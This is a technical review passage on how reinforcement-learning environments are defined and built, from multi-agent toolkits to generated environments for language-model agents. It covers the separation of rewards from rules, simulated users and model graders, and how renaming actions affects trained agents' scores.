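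PettingZoo instead uses an *agent-environment cycle*. One agent observes and acts, the model assigns any resulting rewards, and the next agent takes its turn. Terry and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has an equivalent with simultaneous moves, and vice versa. The cycle therefore covers the same games as a simultaneous-move model, but makes it easier to see which move caused which reward.

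The formal model also contains an extra agent called "environment", which Terry and colleagues compare to Nature in game theory. On its turn, the world updates and responds to the players' moves. The model can therefore attribute a reward, or a player's death, to the environment rather than to another player. The environment is an agent only for this bookkeeping and doesn't need to have goals or learn. It usually doesn't appear in the code, where a program loops over the ordinary agents. OpenSpiel, a library of board and card games, does give Nature turns in the code. When the game reaches a chance move, the user's program picks the outcome at random using a list of probabilities.

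### Separating the rules from the reward

Maisonhaute and colleagues found that PettingZoo, OpenSpiel and three other multi-agent tools all compute rewards inside the environment. This makes it awkward to test the same world with different objectives. One of the tools, MARLlib, has to keep a separate cooperative version of each environment.

Maisonhaute and colleagues propose dividing a multi-agent system into eight modules: the agent, the environment's dynamics, learning, rewards, communication, models of other agents, the evaluation criteria, and the degree of central control during training and use. In each round, the agents first submit their intended actions, the environment then computes the combined effect of those actions, and a separate module calculates the rewards.

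Their own software, MARLKIT, connects the last two phases through *events*, such as "you collected a resource". Each event has a default reward, and the reward module sets how much each agent receives. Suppose three agents collect resources worth 30, 5 and 3. An independent reward module keeps these rewards unchanged, while a cooperative one gives each agent the average, 12.7. The separation isn't complete, because someone still has to decide which events the environment reports and what each is worth by default.

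Maisonhaute and colleagues ran four experiments, each with ten random seeds, and changed one module at a time:

- *Rewards.* Agents competed for scarce resources of very unequal value. The cooperative reward led to the highest total, but one agent always ended up with the least valuable resource. Independent rewards led to a lower total and a more equal division.
- *Central control.* Two hunters had to catch a prey together. Giving them access to shared information during training hardly changed the median result, but made results vary less between runs.
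- *Communication.* In the same hunting game, agents earned more if they shared what they saw.
- *Models of others.* Two cars chose between going and yielding, and one of them switched between five fixed policies. A learner that prepared for the worst mostly yielded. One that counted the other car's last 1,000 actions got a car through most often, but collided more for a while after each switch.

These experiments show that the modules can be exchanged and that exchanging them can greatly change the outcome. No experiment compared MARLKIT with other tools, so the experiments don't show whether researchers reach better conclusions with it. One of the four reward modules in the first experiment worked only in that experiment's environment, so rewards and rules can't always be independent.

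### Environments for language-model agents

A language-model agent may write an email, run code or search a website, so developers can't list every action in its environment in advance. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* contrasts such environments with older simulators, which have predefined states and actions and fixed transition rules. The commands for running an environment have changed much less, and *GEM* (2025), a toolkit for training these agents, keeps `reset` and `step` almost as they were in Gym.

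Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* adds a `state` command and packages each environment in a container, an isolated piece of software that other programs reach over a network. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* announced a hub, run with Meta's PyTorch team, where developers share such environments. OpenEnv standardises how programs access an environment, but the developer who writes the environment defines its rules and objective.

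Other tools separate the task from the environment. *AgentGym2* (2026) keeps the user's request, the starting state and the test for success in a configuration outside the digital environment, so the same environment can serve many tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawEnvKit*, go further and leave states and transitions out of the definition. They generate environments for assistants such as OpenClaw, which use email, calendars and other services on a person's behalf. For the assistant, the possible situations are practically endless. For the programmer, the world is a few small databases. Li and colleagues therefore define an environment as a triple $E = (P, M, C)$:

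- $P$ is the task, written in ordinary language.
- $M$ is the set of tools the agent can call, together with a log of every call.
- $C$ is a list of checks $c_i$ with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1.

The code of the simulated email or calendar service still determines what each call does. Most of the rest comes from a language model. A user asks for, say, ten email tasks of medium difficulty, and the model writes each task, its starting data and its checks. A validator then looks for contradictions and impossible tasks. Li and colleagues produced 1,040 environments this way for \$80, about 8 cents each.

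Li and colleagues report that the generated tasks scored higher for coherence than comparable human-written ones (0.59 against 0.51). They attribute the gap to the fact that the judge, a language model, couldn't read the human authors' grading code. The gap is therefore weak evidence about which tasks are better.

The experiments by Li and colleagues also show how much depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. A *harness* is the software that connects a language model to its tools and organises its work. Li and colleagues count it as part of the agent, but relative to the model it is part of the environment. With the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, eight harnesses scored between 53.2 and 69.0 out of 100, and a simple baseline loop scored 53.3.

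### Rules and rewards from a solved problem

When a language model writes both the environment and the checks, the two may not agree. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting with a mathematical problem that a computer can solve exactly. In one example, a shop has to decide how much stock to order with limited storage and unknown demand. The problem's equations become the rules of the environment, and its solution sets the scale for the reward. A language model only supplies the story and turns the possible decisions into tools.

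If $u$ is what the agent achieves, $u^*$ the best possible result and $u_0$ the result of a simple default policy, the reward is

$$r = \frac{u - u_0}{u^* - u_0},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. If the default policy makes a profit of 40 and the best possible profit is 90, an agent that makes 75 gets a reward of 0.7. The best result assumes full information, so an agent that has to discover the demand may be unable to reach 1.

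Shen and colleagues generated 3,300 environments for a few cents each. They trained a Qwen model on three families of problems, and its average score on five families rose from 0.204 to 0.815. It also improved on eight families it had not trained on. On a separate test that simulates an online shop for a year, it finished with 3.4 times as much money as before training. Models did much better when they saw the same problems fully written out, so finding the relevant information and acting on it in time gave them more trouble than the underlying mathematics did.

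The method guarantees that the reward fits the rules, but only for tasks that someone can express as a solvable problem, which excludes tasks like writing a tactful reply to an angry customer.

### When a model is part of the environment

For tasks like that one, developers often have a language model play the customer, grade the reply, or both. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* allows for environments whose transition rules are learned, or come from a language model or human feedback.

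A simulated customer is a trained model, but its weights can stay fixed while the agent trains. It is then a fixed function of the conversation so far, which fits the usual definition of an environment. Its objective comes partly from its instructions, such as "get a refund", and partly from habits learned in training, such as politeness. If developers train the customer along with the agent, the agent's environment contains another learner.

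These habits affect test results. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tests, replacing people with simulated customers raised the agent's success rate by up to 14 percentage points. That is nearly as large as the difference between the best and worst harnesses in Li and colleagues' tests. A developer who changes both the agent and the simulated customer can't tell which change raised the score.

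A model that grades supplies the objective rather than the rules. Shen and colleagues point out that such a judge has to be validated itself. Li and colleagues limit its influence. In their benchmark, breaking a safety rule reduces the score to zero, and otherwise

$$\text{score} = 0.8 \times \text{completion} + 0.2 \times \text{robustness},$$

where robustness is the share of deliberately inserted software errors that the agent recovers from. A model may control at most 55% of the completion score, and so at most 44% of the total. In practice its influence can be greater than that suggests. Every agent tested had a robustness score of 100%, so the agents differed only in safety and completion.

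Using models inside an environment also makes results harder to reproduce. Brockman and colleagues gave each Gym environment a version number and promised to raise it after any change, because scores from different versions wouldn't be comparable. If a company updates the model behind a simulated customer or a grader, the environment changes even though its own code stays the same. A version number is useful only if it also identifies the exact model.

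### Names in the interface

Language-model agents can read about an environment before they act in it. In the framework of *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), each environment begins with a written description of the task and the available actions, and its designer decides how much to reveal about the rules. The wording of the interface can therefore affect what the agent does, although action names are arbitrary in the mathematical definition. Under that definition, renaming "Left" to "Port" in the matching game leaves the game unchanged.

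Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested whether the names of actions affect how well agents perform after training on *trajectories*, which are recordings of a stronger model doing similar tasks. They took 16 environments from two benchmarks and renamed the actions, first with synonyms and then with meaningless symbols. The tasks and the effects of each action stayed the same, and the agent still received a full description of what each action did. An agent that had learned what the actions do should therefore have performed almost as well as before.

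The table gives some of the scores for WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks.

| Environment | Agent | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | AgentLM-14B, trained on trajectories | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| WebShop | GPT-3.5 | 46 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| WebShop | GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-14B before training | 50.5 | 49 | 45 |
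| ALFWorld | Qwen3-14B after training | 55 | 44 | 36 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma3-4B before training | 7.5 | 7 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma3-4B after training | 30.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

AgentLM-14B beat both GPT models in the original shop but failed almost completely after the change. Gu and colleagues found that trained agents sometimes kept trying to use the old names, which no longer worked. The GPT models differ from AgentLM in much more than this training, so the comparison isn't ideal. GPT-5-mini also failed with symbols, so dependence on names isn't limited to agents trained on trajectories.

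The ALFWorld results are better evidence because they compare the same model before and after training. Training raised Qwen3-14B's score by 4.5 points with the original names, but with new names the trained model did worse than the untrained one. Gemma3-4B kept a small part of its gain with synonyms and none with symbols. Someone who tested only with the original names would have concluded that training made both models better at household tasks.

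The effect varies between environments. In a database test, AgentLM-14B scored 38 with the original names and 38.3 with either set of new names, while the larger AgentLM-70B fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms. Gu and colleagues suggest breaking long recordings that involve many tools into simpler ones that each focus on one tool, so that agents get more practice with what each tool does.
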